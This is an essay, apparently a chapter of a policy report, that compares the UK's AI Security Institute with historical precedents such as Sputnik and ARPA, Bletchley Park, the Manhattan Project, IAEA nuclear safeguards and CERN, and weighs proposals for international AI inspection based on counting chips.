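The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. In *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, Van Atta considers it a minor technological achievement in retrospect, but one with a huge psychological and political effect. He quotes a history on NASA's website that calls "hysteria" the only word for the American mood the next day. Americans also had a military reason to worry, because a country that could launch a satellite could launch a nuclear missile at them.

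President Eisenhower and his advisers concluded that the existing system of military research had failed to respond to the Soviet threat. On 7 February 1958, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed DARPA. The agency reported to the defense secretary and was independent of the armed services' research organisations, so that it could take risks they would not. It first worked on space, missile defence and detecting nuclear tests. NASA soon took over the civilian space programme, and about half of ARPA's staff left for NASA or returned to the services. In 1962 the agency opened a computing office under J. C. R. Licklider, whose ideas led to the personal computer and the internet.

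Donelan explained the comparison when she opened the Bletchley Park summit (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). She said that ChatGPT had surprised people, and that Sputnik had "spawned new technologies, institutions, and visions" and led humanity to the moon. She presumably saw her own institute as one of the new institutions that such a surprise should produce.

### Two missions about surprise

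The British institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. DARPA's *Strategic Vision* described the American agency's original mission as "to prevent technological surprise". The wording is so similar that the British may have copied it from the Americans.

There is some circumstantial evidence that the AI Security Institute borrowed from ARPA, but no document that shows it. Donelan quoted Licklider in her summit speech, though she called him a "computing pioneer" and did not mention ARPA. Matt Clifford, vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board, also chaired ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research modelled on ARPA. But the institute's founding paper does not mention ARPA either, and on its first anniversary the institute wrote that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be.

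The neat wording of ARPA's mission may also have come later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) quotes a February 1958 law that authorised the defense secretary to "engage in such advanced projects" as his department's research responsibilities required. The quoted passage does not mention surprise. The research service also gives a second reason for creating ARPA, to invest in promising ideas that needed longer to develop.

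### Why surprise can justify spending

The Sputnik comparison works as a justification because surprise is evidence of ignorance, even when the surprising event does no harm. Sputnik itself hurt nobody, but an official surprised by a harmless event has reason to think that a harmful one could also come as a surprise, and therefore to pay for better knowledge before any damage occurs. That suited the British government, which had no AI disaster to point to.

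In the same speech, Donelan praised a different sort of precedent, the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. She said governments had agreed the treaty within two years of the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. Scientists had already found the damage by then, whereas Donelan admitted that people still disagreed about whether, how and when the risks of AI would materialise.

There was good evidence in 2023 that AI was poorly understood. The technology ministry had only one frontier AI researcher. In PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, Clifford wrote that governments had so far lacked the skills and infrastructure to understand what AI systems could do. Donelan told an audience in Washington that "nobody has a full handle on the risks", according to the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023).

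Clifford, however, called it a mistake to see ChatGPT as a "watershed moment", because it was one point on an exponential curve. GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, had taken 100 million times as much computing power to create as a model that had beaten humans at a visual recognition task a decade earlier, an average increase of about sixfold a year. Anyone following the trend could have expected much larger models, though not necessarily a chatbot that would become so widely discussed.

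This strengthens the case for an institute, if anything. If officials were surprised by a trend that outsiders could follow, they had not been paying attention. Clifford added that nobody, including the companies, knew what the next increase in computing power would let models do. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power goes into a model, but finding out what it can do requires testing it.

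The argument from surprise still supports only modest conclusions. Even a careful forecaster will sometimes see a one-in-twenty event happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of negligence. It also doesn't show how much research a government should fund. At Brookings, Chinasa Okolo asked Donelan whether the British and American institutes were enough for the scale of the problem. Donelan said they were, citing the British team's expertise, its funding, the evaluations it had already done and the companies' agreement to testing before release. Those were good reasons to think the work could start at once, but they did not show that it would be enough.

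### The warning Eisenhower had

The American government was less surprised by Sputnik than people usually assume. CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), a notice about newly declassified documents, describes the launch as a shock to the public and the press but not to policymakers or intelligence officers. The CIA had alerted Eisenhower to the Soviet programme in 1955, and in June 1957 it reported that a launch was imminent. The CIA has an interest in emphasising its own warnings, but DARPA also accepts that people knew both countries were working on satellites as part of an international scientific programme.

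So the United States was unprepared even though its leaders were informed. Defense Media Network quotes an account in which each of the armed services had a space programme but gave it low priority. If that is right, Sputnik is an awkward precedent for a body that mainly produces knowledge, because a 1950s equivalent of the British institute might have told Eisenhower roughly what the CIA was already telling him.

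ARPA could do something about the low priority because it had money for its own projects. The UK government described the British institute's evaluations as an "early warning system", but someone else has to act on the warnings. ARPA also sometimes depended on others. Van Atta describes how the agency demonstrated the potential of unmanned aircraft and then left others to pay for developing them. It took more than a decade, and special attention from senior defence officials, for the work to produce results.

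The institute may do more than the CIA did to prevent the kind of public shock that followed Sputnik, because it publishes its research, whereas the CIA's warnings were secret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. People who have read about such results should be less surprised if a criminal does the same.

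### Building technology and testing it

Sputnik was built by a rival state that would not let American engineers inspect the rocket. ChatGPT was a commercial product from a company in a friendly country, and OpenAI and its competitors were willing to discuss access, which made it easier for the British government to learn about the technology. Research may have been harder to fund in the long run, however, because a popular app, unlike a hostile power, does not give politicians a lasting reason to pay for it.

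The two governments differed more in what they did next. ARPA responded to surprise by developing technology, and as DARPA it now also aims to surprise America's adversaries. Van Atta lists the principle "Create surprise; don't just seek to avoid it" among the reasons for its success. The agency has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and others to do its research. The Congressional Research Service put its budget at roughly $3 billion a year in 2021. The British institute employs its own researchers and mostly examines models built by others. A closer copy of ARPA would have funded new AI systems, which was nearer to the taskforce's original purpose in April 2023 than to what it became.

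One of ARPA's first programmes, VELA, resembles the institute's work. The agency developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests, using satellites for those in the atmosphere and in space, and seismic instruments for those underground. The satellites' monitoring supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. VELA's researchers built instruments to monitor another country's technology, much as the institute's staff build tests for other developers' models. The researchers did not need Soviet permission, however, whereas the institute needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. VELA would still have been a better precedent for a testing institute than the moon landing, which Donelan mentioned.

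### The codebreakers

Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, hosted the AI Safety Summit. When the UK Government announced the venue, it called it "a significant location in the history of computer science development". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that nowhere could be more fitting, recalling that Turing and his colleagues had cracked the German Enigma cipher there and used the world's first electronic computer.

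Donelan quoted Turing's 1950 remark that "we can only see a short distance ahead", but can see plenty that needs doing. The remark suits an institute whose purpose is to see further. She also quoted Good's line, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", to defend attention to risks that many people thought fanciful. A year later, the institute's staff preferred to say that "AI safety isn't sci-fi".

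Good's remark comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

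Good's essay is an odd choice of authority for a safety institute, because it opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers (*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*), Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over. The note gives a government more reason to study AI risk than the essay does, but offers much less hope that studying it would help.

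Ministers could have used the Bletchley Park analogy more than they did. The wartime government recruited outstanding mathematicians to find out what an opponent was doing, and they built new machines to do it. The institute recruits technical experts and builds tools for a similar purpose. But the codebreakers had some of the world's most advanced computers, whereas Clifford observed that private companies have dominated AI more than any other strategically important technology of the past 200 years. The codebreakers also worked in complete secrecy. According to Barrat, Churchill had their machines smashed into pieces no bigger than a fist, and the staff had to keep quiet for thirty years.

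### General Groves

The army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb. In September it put Leslie Groves, an army engineer who supervised the construction of the Pentagon, in charge. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that many people involved had found progress too slow and that the project needed someone more aggressive. The day after his appointment Groves acquired 1,250 tons of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*.

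Hogarth made his Manhattan Project comparison in the "Moving fast matters" section of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. He was thanking Ollie Ilott for building a team quickly, with the summit eight weeks away. The comparison makes sense as praise for an administrator, and Hogarth did not use it to argue that the taskforce should exist.

The Manhattan Project would have been a poor argument for a safety institute. Groves believed that the war required scientists to go from laboratory research to production in record time, and *The Manhattan Project*, from the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, acknowledges that this might mean cutting short their usual caution. A safety institute exists partly to supply caution that developers may lack. In 2023, the AI companies competing to build the best model had more in common with Groves than did the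 people who wanted to test their work.

### The worry about a race

The objection to this imagery is that it encourages countries to race. Americans responded to Sputnik largely by trying to get ahead of the Soviet Union. In November 1957 Eisenhower told them to expect discoveries more startling than nuclear fission and asked, "Will we be the ones to make them?" A politician who hears that AI has had its Sputnik moment could easily conclude that his country should build faster, which would leave less time for testing. The Manhattan Project suggests a race even more directly, and Good came to fear this kind of competition.

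Donelan gave some grounds for the worry in a speech at Brookings less than two weeks after the summit. She said Britain and the United States had "a responsibility to compete with China" in order to stand up for their values. She also celebrated China's signature on the summit's declaration.

In her defence, she had called ChatGPT a Sputnik moment "for humanity", which presented it as a surprise to everyone rather than a defeat for any one country. She used the phrase to argue for understanding AI and cooperating on its risks, at a summit to which Britain had invited China despite criticism. Building a rival to ChatGPT was not among the tasks set out in the institute's founding paper. This defence is a good one for the institute but less convincing for the government as a whole, because the technology ministry kept the task of strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

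The institute's mission later took on a more national focus. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reports that in May 2025, three months after the name change, the government refined the mission to focus on understanding the most serious risks from AI. The evidence was meant to help policymakers "keep the country safe".

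## The International Atomic Energy Agency and nuclear safeguards

Hogarth's remark about General Groves referred to building the atomic bomb. In 2023 politicians more often cited nuclear history to convey how much harm AI might do, or to argue for an international body with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

Sunak used the nuclear comparison to convey the harm AI could do. In his October speech, he quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he made the same comparison to reporters at Bletchley Park a week later.

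Comparing the size of two dangers gives people a reason to take the newer one seriously, but it doesn't show which institutions to build. The experts' statement also mentions pandemics, which governments fight through vaccines and disease surveillance rather than through arms inspections.

### From OpenAI to Downing Street

The best-known proposal for an international AI inspectorate came from OpenAI, one of the companies it would have inspected. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how companies released them. Altman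 and his colleagues thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the plan workable.

The proposal would have required little of OpenAI at the time. It exempted the systems then on sale, whose risks OpenAI thought comparable to those of other internet technologies, and OpenAI wrote that an agency would be needed "eventually". Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the agency's future rules, and individual countries could then put them into law. Altman and his colleagues also wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave national governments to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

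Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* reports that Sunak discussed regulation with Altman at about this time. In early June The Times reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. NDTV's syndicated version, *Rishi Sunak considers global AI watchdog to oversee threats*, says the plans were at an early stage, though the government might recruit quickly if Sunak went ahead. An unnamed minister called Britain "the best place" for such a body because so many leading companies had a strong presence there.

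Others retold the story in more definite terms. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, a commentary on the Prime Minister's trip to Washington that week, described a three-part "grand plan" that he would put to the President: a summit, a watchdog like the IAEA, and a research body linked to the physics laboratory CERN. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, told the press that the IAEA and CERN were both suitable models.

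In public Sunak promised much less. The White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (Biden, 2023), shows that he announced the summit and an agreement to work with the United States on AI safety on 8 June. A reporter asked how regulating AI would go better than the world's efforts on climate change. Sunak replied that countries should bring the spirit of the annual UN climate conferences to AI, and that he and Biden wanted to discuss "guardrails" with other governments. He did not mention a watchdog in that answer or in his opening statement.

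Four days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. That is the closest he came to confirming the newspaper reports. An agency in London would have fitted that description, but so would a series of summits, and the summit was the only international plan he announced in the speech. The claim that Sunak proposed an IAEA for AI therefore depends on unnamed officials describing an idea still under discussion.

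UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more direct, making both kinds of nuclear comparison at one press briefing on the same day as Sunak's speech. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he relayed the experts' warning that AI was a threat on a par with nuclear war. According to VOA, he then told reporters that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states had the authority to create one. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) described him as backing a proposal by AI executives.

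By July the idea had already become vaguer. Britain, then chairing the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting on AI, where Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body. The United Nations reported that he named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's climate panel as possible models. The new body would gather expertise and make it available to governments, and might support joint research, none of which would require inspections.

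### Why Britain built an institute without inspectors

By October, British officials were touring foreign capitals to agree a statement on AI risks and were proposing a global role for Britain's existing taskforce, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, which cites The Guardian. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, predicted in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) that the summit would produce no new international regulatory framework. It thought the summit and the new AI institute could still succeed if they helped countries agree on the major risks and helped governments that knew little about AI learn more.

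When Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, he did not say what had happened to the watchdog. His reasons for not rushing into regulation at home apply even more strongly to a treaty. If officials did not yet understand the technology well enough to write a British law, they could hardly have written international inspection rules. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government said that evidence on the risks would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance", which left room for something more ambitious later.

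Britain also had practical reasons to choose a research institute. It could fund one from its own budget and open it in a week, but a body with the right to enter facilities in other countries needs those countries' consent. The most important were the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and China.

A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had prepared it for Sunak, explained why China was not part of the agreement on testing models before release, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). China had joined the work on the scientific report, but the testing agreement covered only the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Clifford said the organisers had decided early on that they could not discuss "quite intrusive safety testing" with a country that had no security cooperation with Britain. He also said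 Chinese and Western companies served entirely separate markets. He thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime, though standards might converge.

That rules out an IAEA for AI in the near term more firmly than Sunak's remarks about innovation do. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the nuclear agency, even during the Cold War. An AI agency with only Western members could check only Western companies, which their own governments could do without it.

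Clifford also told the committee that the companies had agreed to "logging-free" tests, in which they would not use the testers' questions to build future models. He said governments should be able to test at least as much of a model as the company planned to release, whether that was only a chatbot or the whole model. In effect, Britain had carried out the voluntary first step in OpenAI's plan.

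### The bargain of 1957

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, quotes its statute, which requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

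The agency's two tasks, promoting nuclear technology and controlling it, formed a bargain. A country without the technology had little reason to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories unless it also got help building reactors or using isotopes in medicine. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, ask whether the same combination could work for AI. An obvious risk is that the help may itself spread dangerous skills. Law and Ho cite the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who argued in 2009 that receiving civil nuclear cooperation had made countries more likely to seek weapons.

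*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that the agency began small. Its first safeguards rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Their scope expanded greatly after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed to put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

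### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it has and where, and provides the designs of the plants that handle it. Each plant then records what material arrives, what leaves and what is in stock, and the state reports the totals to the agency.

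Inspectors use these accounts to calculate how much material is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a storage facility begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether someone has taken it or the scales are slightly inaccurate.

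To judge how serious a shortfall is, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235; natural uranium contains 0.7%. The plutonium figure allows for some loss during manufacture; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month if the material could go into a weapon quickly, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing.

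Inspectors visit the plants to check that the accounts are true. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation and take samples for analysis. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These extra measures are essential at large plants, where accounting alone is too imprecise. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

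These measures can show only whether a state has diverted material it declared. In the 1980s Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared sites while working towards a bomb in buildings it had not declared, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which states may decline to sign. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and making centrifuge parts. It must let inspectors visit places beyond the declared plants, often at a day's notice, and take environmental samples there.

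When inspectors find a breach that the state won't explain or correct, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the agency's board of 35 member states. The board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. The agency itself cannot force a state to comply. It reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, after finding signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

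The agency's record is good on the whole. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) call it "extraordinarily successful" at safeguards, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit it with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, with North Korea as the exception. At the time, they also counted Iran among the successes. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The inspectors had reported what they knew, but governments decided how to respond.

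### Copies leave nothing missing

Afina and Lewis nevertheless reject the IAEA as a model for AI, in the best-known Chatham House objection to the idea. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a state that controls access to the materials controls access to the weapon. These materials give off distinctive signals, and routine inspections can detect tiny traces of them. AI is software with uses throughout society, and the spread of open-source models makes it harder still to contain.

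The safeguards equation would not detect the theft of an AI model. It works because plutonium taken from a store is no longer there, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. An agency can return stolen plutonium to its store, but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a file. Clifford described to the Commons committee a related worry about open-source models, which critics call "irreversible proliferation" because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

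AI inspectors would also need a way to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Measuring uranium enrichment can help to distinguish a civil nuclear programme from a military one, because reactor fuel is usually less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons use about 90%. But the same AI model may help a company to find flaws in its own software and help a criminal to attack it. Hatz relays a suggestion from a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that engineers should first make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart. That would be useful but still requires research, whereas physicists could already measure enrichment when the agency was founded in 1957.

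A second common objection is that companies develop AI, whereas states developed the bomb. This objection is weaker than it looks because private companies own many of the world's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them under agreements with their governments. An AI agency could inspect AI companies in the same way if governments agreed. Belfield contrasts an agency like the IAEA, which would check companies and data centres itself, with a design by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify each country's regulators and leave those regulators to oversee the companies.

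Getting the necessary states to agree would be a harder problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France voluntarily accept some inspections of civil sites. An agency for frontier AI would have to inspect the leading countries, above all the United States and China. Neither has ever had to open its nuclear weapons programme to the kind of inspection an AI agency would require of its most advanced companies. People who cite the IAEA seldom mention this difference, though it may be the biggest one.

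### The disputed danger

Afina and Lewis also argue that the nuclear regime grew out of an undeniable danger. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons did, and fear of nuclear war was a main reason for founding the agency. They wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential or catastrophic risk, and that talk of catastrophe was distracting people from documented harms to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups.

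Belfield concedes that scientists did not agree about the risks of future systems. He replies that governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations would provide independent evidence on other risks. That evidence has grown, notably through the British institute's cybersecurity tests, but it bears on misuse and settles much less about whether people could lose control of AI altogether. Belfield's reply is a better argument for testing institutes than for an international inspectorate, because it makes any further agreement depend on the institutes' results.

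Agreement about the danger was not enough in the nuclear case either. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan a year after Hiroshima, when the danger was already clear. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from anyone else. If they are right, better evidence of what AI can do would not bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement unless each also concluded that restraint served its own interests.

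Afina and Lewis prefer alternatives such as an approval process like the American drug regulator's, a European reference laboratory for genetically modified food, and an international panel of experts. Some of these have the same weakness they find in the nuclear model. If AI is nearly impossible to contain because people can copy it, a drug-style regulator will also struggle to control an AI system once it is on the internet, although the regulator would at least have examined it beforehand.

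### Chips as uranium

Supporters of inspection propose counting the hardware, which is a good answer to the point about software. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, even though the trained model may be a file. Hatz finds this argument in several of the works she reviewed. Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the longest case for it, stressing that chips are physical objects and that very few companies can make them.

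According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He wrote that another increase of that size was possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. He therefore thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

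He proposes an International AI Agency, supported by an agreement on who may buy advanced chips. Most of the elements of safeguards have a counterpart in his plan:

| Nuclear safeguards | Belfield's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| A state declares its nuclear material | Companies report large training runs in advance, and a registry gives each advanced chip a unique number |
| Significant quantity | A training run of 10²⁶ operations |
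| Accounts of stocks and transfers | Records of who has held each chip, and usage reports from data centres |
| Inspection of plants | Random electronic checks on chips, and later visits to data centres |
| Referral to the Security Council | Loss of the right to import advanced chips |

In the electronic checks, an auditor would send an unannounced mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A late answer could mean that the chip is busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing, so the company would keep its secrets. Mauricio Baker drew on the history of arms control in a 2023 study, one of the works Hatz reviewed, to argue that such methods might make AI agreements no harder to verify than successful nuclear ones if engineers develop the methods in time.

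Belfield's penalty could be quicker than the Security Council's, because the few countries that control the supply of chips could impose it without a UN vote. But it would not affect chips already delivered, and it would give the excluded countries a strong reason to build their own factories. It would also give a small group of rich countries control of the regime. Hatz notes that critics have long made this complaint about the nuclear regime.

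Chips are harder to find than uranium. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, in Hatz's summary, that chips give off no radiation, and that counting them offers no protection once a developer has released a trained model or a thief has copied it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so people who obtain a copy may never own enough hardware to attract an inspector's attention.

### When the significant quantity shrinks

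Algorithmic efficiency is a more fundamental problem for the reply about chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model to the same level of ability with less computation. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that first took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only about 10²⁴ four years later, roughly an eightieth as much. An equivalent drop in the plutonium needed for a bomb would be from 8 kilograms to about 100 grams.

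Physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon from falling over time, so the agency can keep the same figure in its manual for decades. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its inspection threshold to catch the same abilities, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only the few largest developers, but an agency could not raise the threshold and still catch the same abilities.

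His paper assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power. He says that significant algorithmic improvements, or ways of spreading a training run over many distant sites, would make his proposals "much less motivating".

The argument from chips still holds in a narrower form. Companies with the most hardware also benefit from better methods, so they will probably still reach each new ability first, and an agency that counted chips would know where to look for it. Governments would have some warning, perhaps a few years, before others could reach the same ability with fewer chips. That warning is valuable if governments can use the time to prepare defences. The IAEA has had a more lasting effect, because a country that lacks plutonium today will still need about 8 kilograms of it for a bomb twenty years from now.

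### Proposals and refusals since 2025

By 2025 few researchers wanted to copy the IAEA exactly. Hatz found that it was among the models they discussed most often, and that supporters valued its combination of standards, inspection and technical help. But most of the analyses she reviewed stressed its limits, including its trouble with enforcement. Many concluded that governments should combine functions from several institutions rather than reproduce any single one. Hatz expects that AI governance may become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge.

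Some newer proposals borrow from other parts of nuclear history. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan named after Eisenhower's speech, proposed that member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that a country that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres, and that this threat might deter it. Their scheme does not require the great powers to accept inspectors, but each power must judge correctly without them how far the others have got.

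Governments moved away from inspection. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the American order that had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That August the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither with any power to inspect. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. An agency that could not enter American data centres would be unable to inspect many of the projects that OpenAI had wanted it to cover.

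At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said again that the world might need something like the IAEA, and that such a body would have to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The IAEA itself took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme to adopt the Additional Protocol.

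## CERN

The newspaper reports of June 2023 paired the nuclear inspectorate with a second model, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments fund CERN jointly so that their scientists can use machines too expensive for one country. It has no inspectors and regulates nobody. Most people who called for "a CERN for AI" hoped to fund AI research in the same way, but they disagreed about what the research should be for.

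### A laboratory founded by treaty

Twelve European countries signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Many leading physicists had left Europe for the United States before or during the war, and American laboratories were building particle accelerators that few European governments could afford. A shared laboratory would give physicists a reason to stay and get recent enemies working together. The founders mainly wanted to catch up with the Americans, and were not trying to prevent a disaster.

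The convention limits CERN to fundamental research, with "no concern with work for military requirements", and requires it to make its results generally available. Members fund the annual budget of somewhat over a billion Swiss francs roughly in proportion to their national income. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total, but every member has one vote on the governing council. Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025.

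The best-known project that CERN's members have funded together is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide. The council approved it in 1994, and it first ran in 2008, in a tunnel that had housed an earlier machine. In 2012 two separate teams, each with its own detector, used it to find the Higgs boson. More than 10,000 scientists use CERN's equipment, most of whom work for universities and institutes elsewhere. The United States has never been a member, but it helped pay for the collider, and many American physicists work there.

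### A phrase with several meanings

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a CERN for AI to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Much like CERN, his proposed institution would have generous funding for basic research, bring together scientists from many disciplines, and share its results worldwide.

By 2023 people were using the comparison more loosely. That May, Marcus and Sam Altman testified at a US Senate hearing on AI. According to The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance*, both called for an international regulatory body, which people likened sometimes to CERN and sometimes to the IAEA. CERN is a poor comparison for a regulator because it does not regulate anything.

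*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes several versions of an international AI project. It could provide computing power for any large piece of AI research, or concentrate on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or on making AI systems safer and easier to control. The paper's argument for all of these versions is that countries could share the cost, as they did for CERN and the International Space Station, which needed specialised and very expensive equipment. The computers that train frontier models are expensive too, and the paper suggests that countries might even share the cost of chip factories.

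### Hogarth's island

The most drastic version came from Hogarth (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a Financial Times essay published two months before ministers made him chair of the taskforce. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that could develop on its own and transform the world. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and he thought the leading companies were racing to build such a system without knowing how to control it. In 2021 he had counted fewer than 100 researchers at the main AI laboratories working on alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match human values. These researchers made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's.

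Hogarth described a "thought experiment" he called the Island, in which experts trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility disconnected from outside networks. Governments would make all other attempts illegal, and developers could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. He conceded that this might sound like *Jurassic Park*, but said CERN was a real precedent for "removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research" and entrusting it to an intergovernmental organisation.

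CERN is a poor precedent for Hogarth's Island. Particle physics had little profit motive to remove, and its findings are not especially dangerous. CERN also has no monopoly, because other countries are free to build accelerators and several have. The Baruch Plan is much closer, because it would have given an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. But the plan failed, so it would have encouraged Hogarth's readers less than a laboratory that has worked for 70 years.

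The Island's research would also have to stay secret. Hatz cites a 2022 study by Toby Ord of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a site as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Hogarth's ban on outside projects is meant to deal with those rivals, but the ban would need something like the inspectorate that governments had declined to create.

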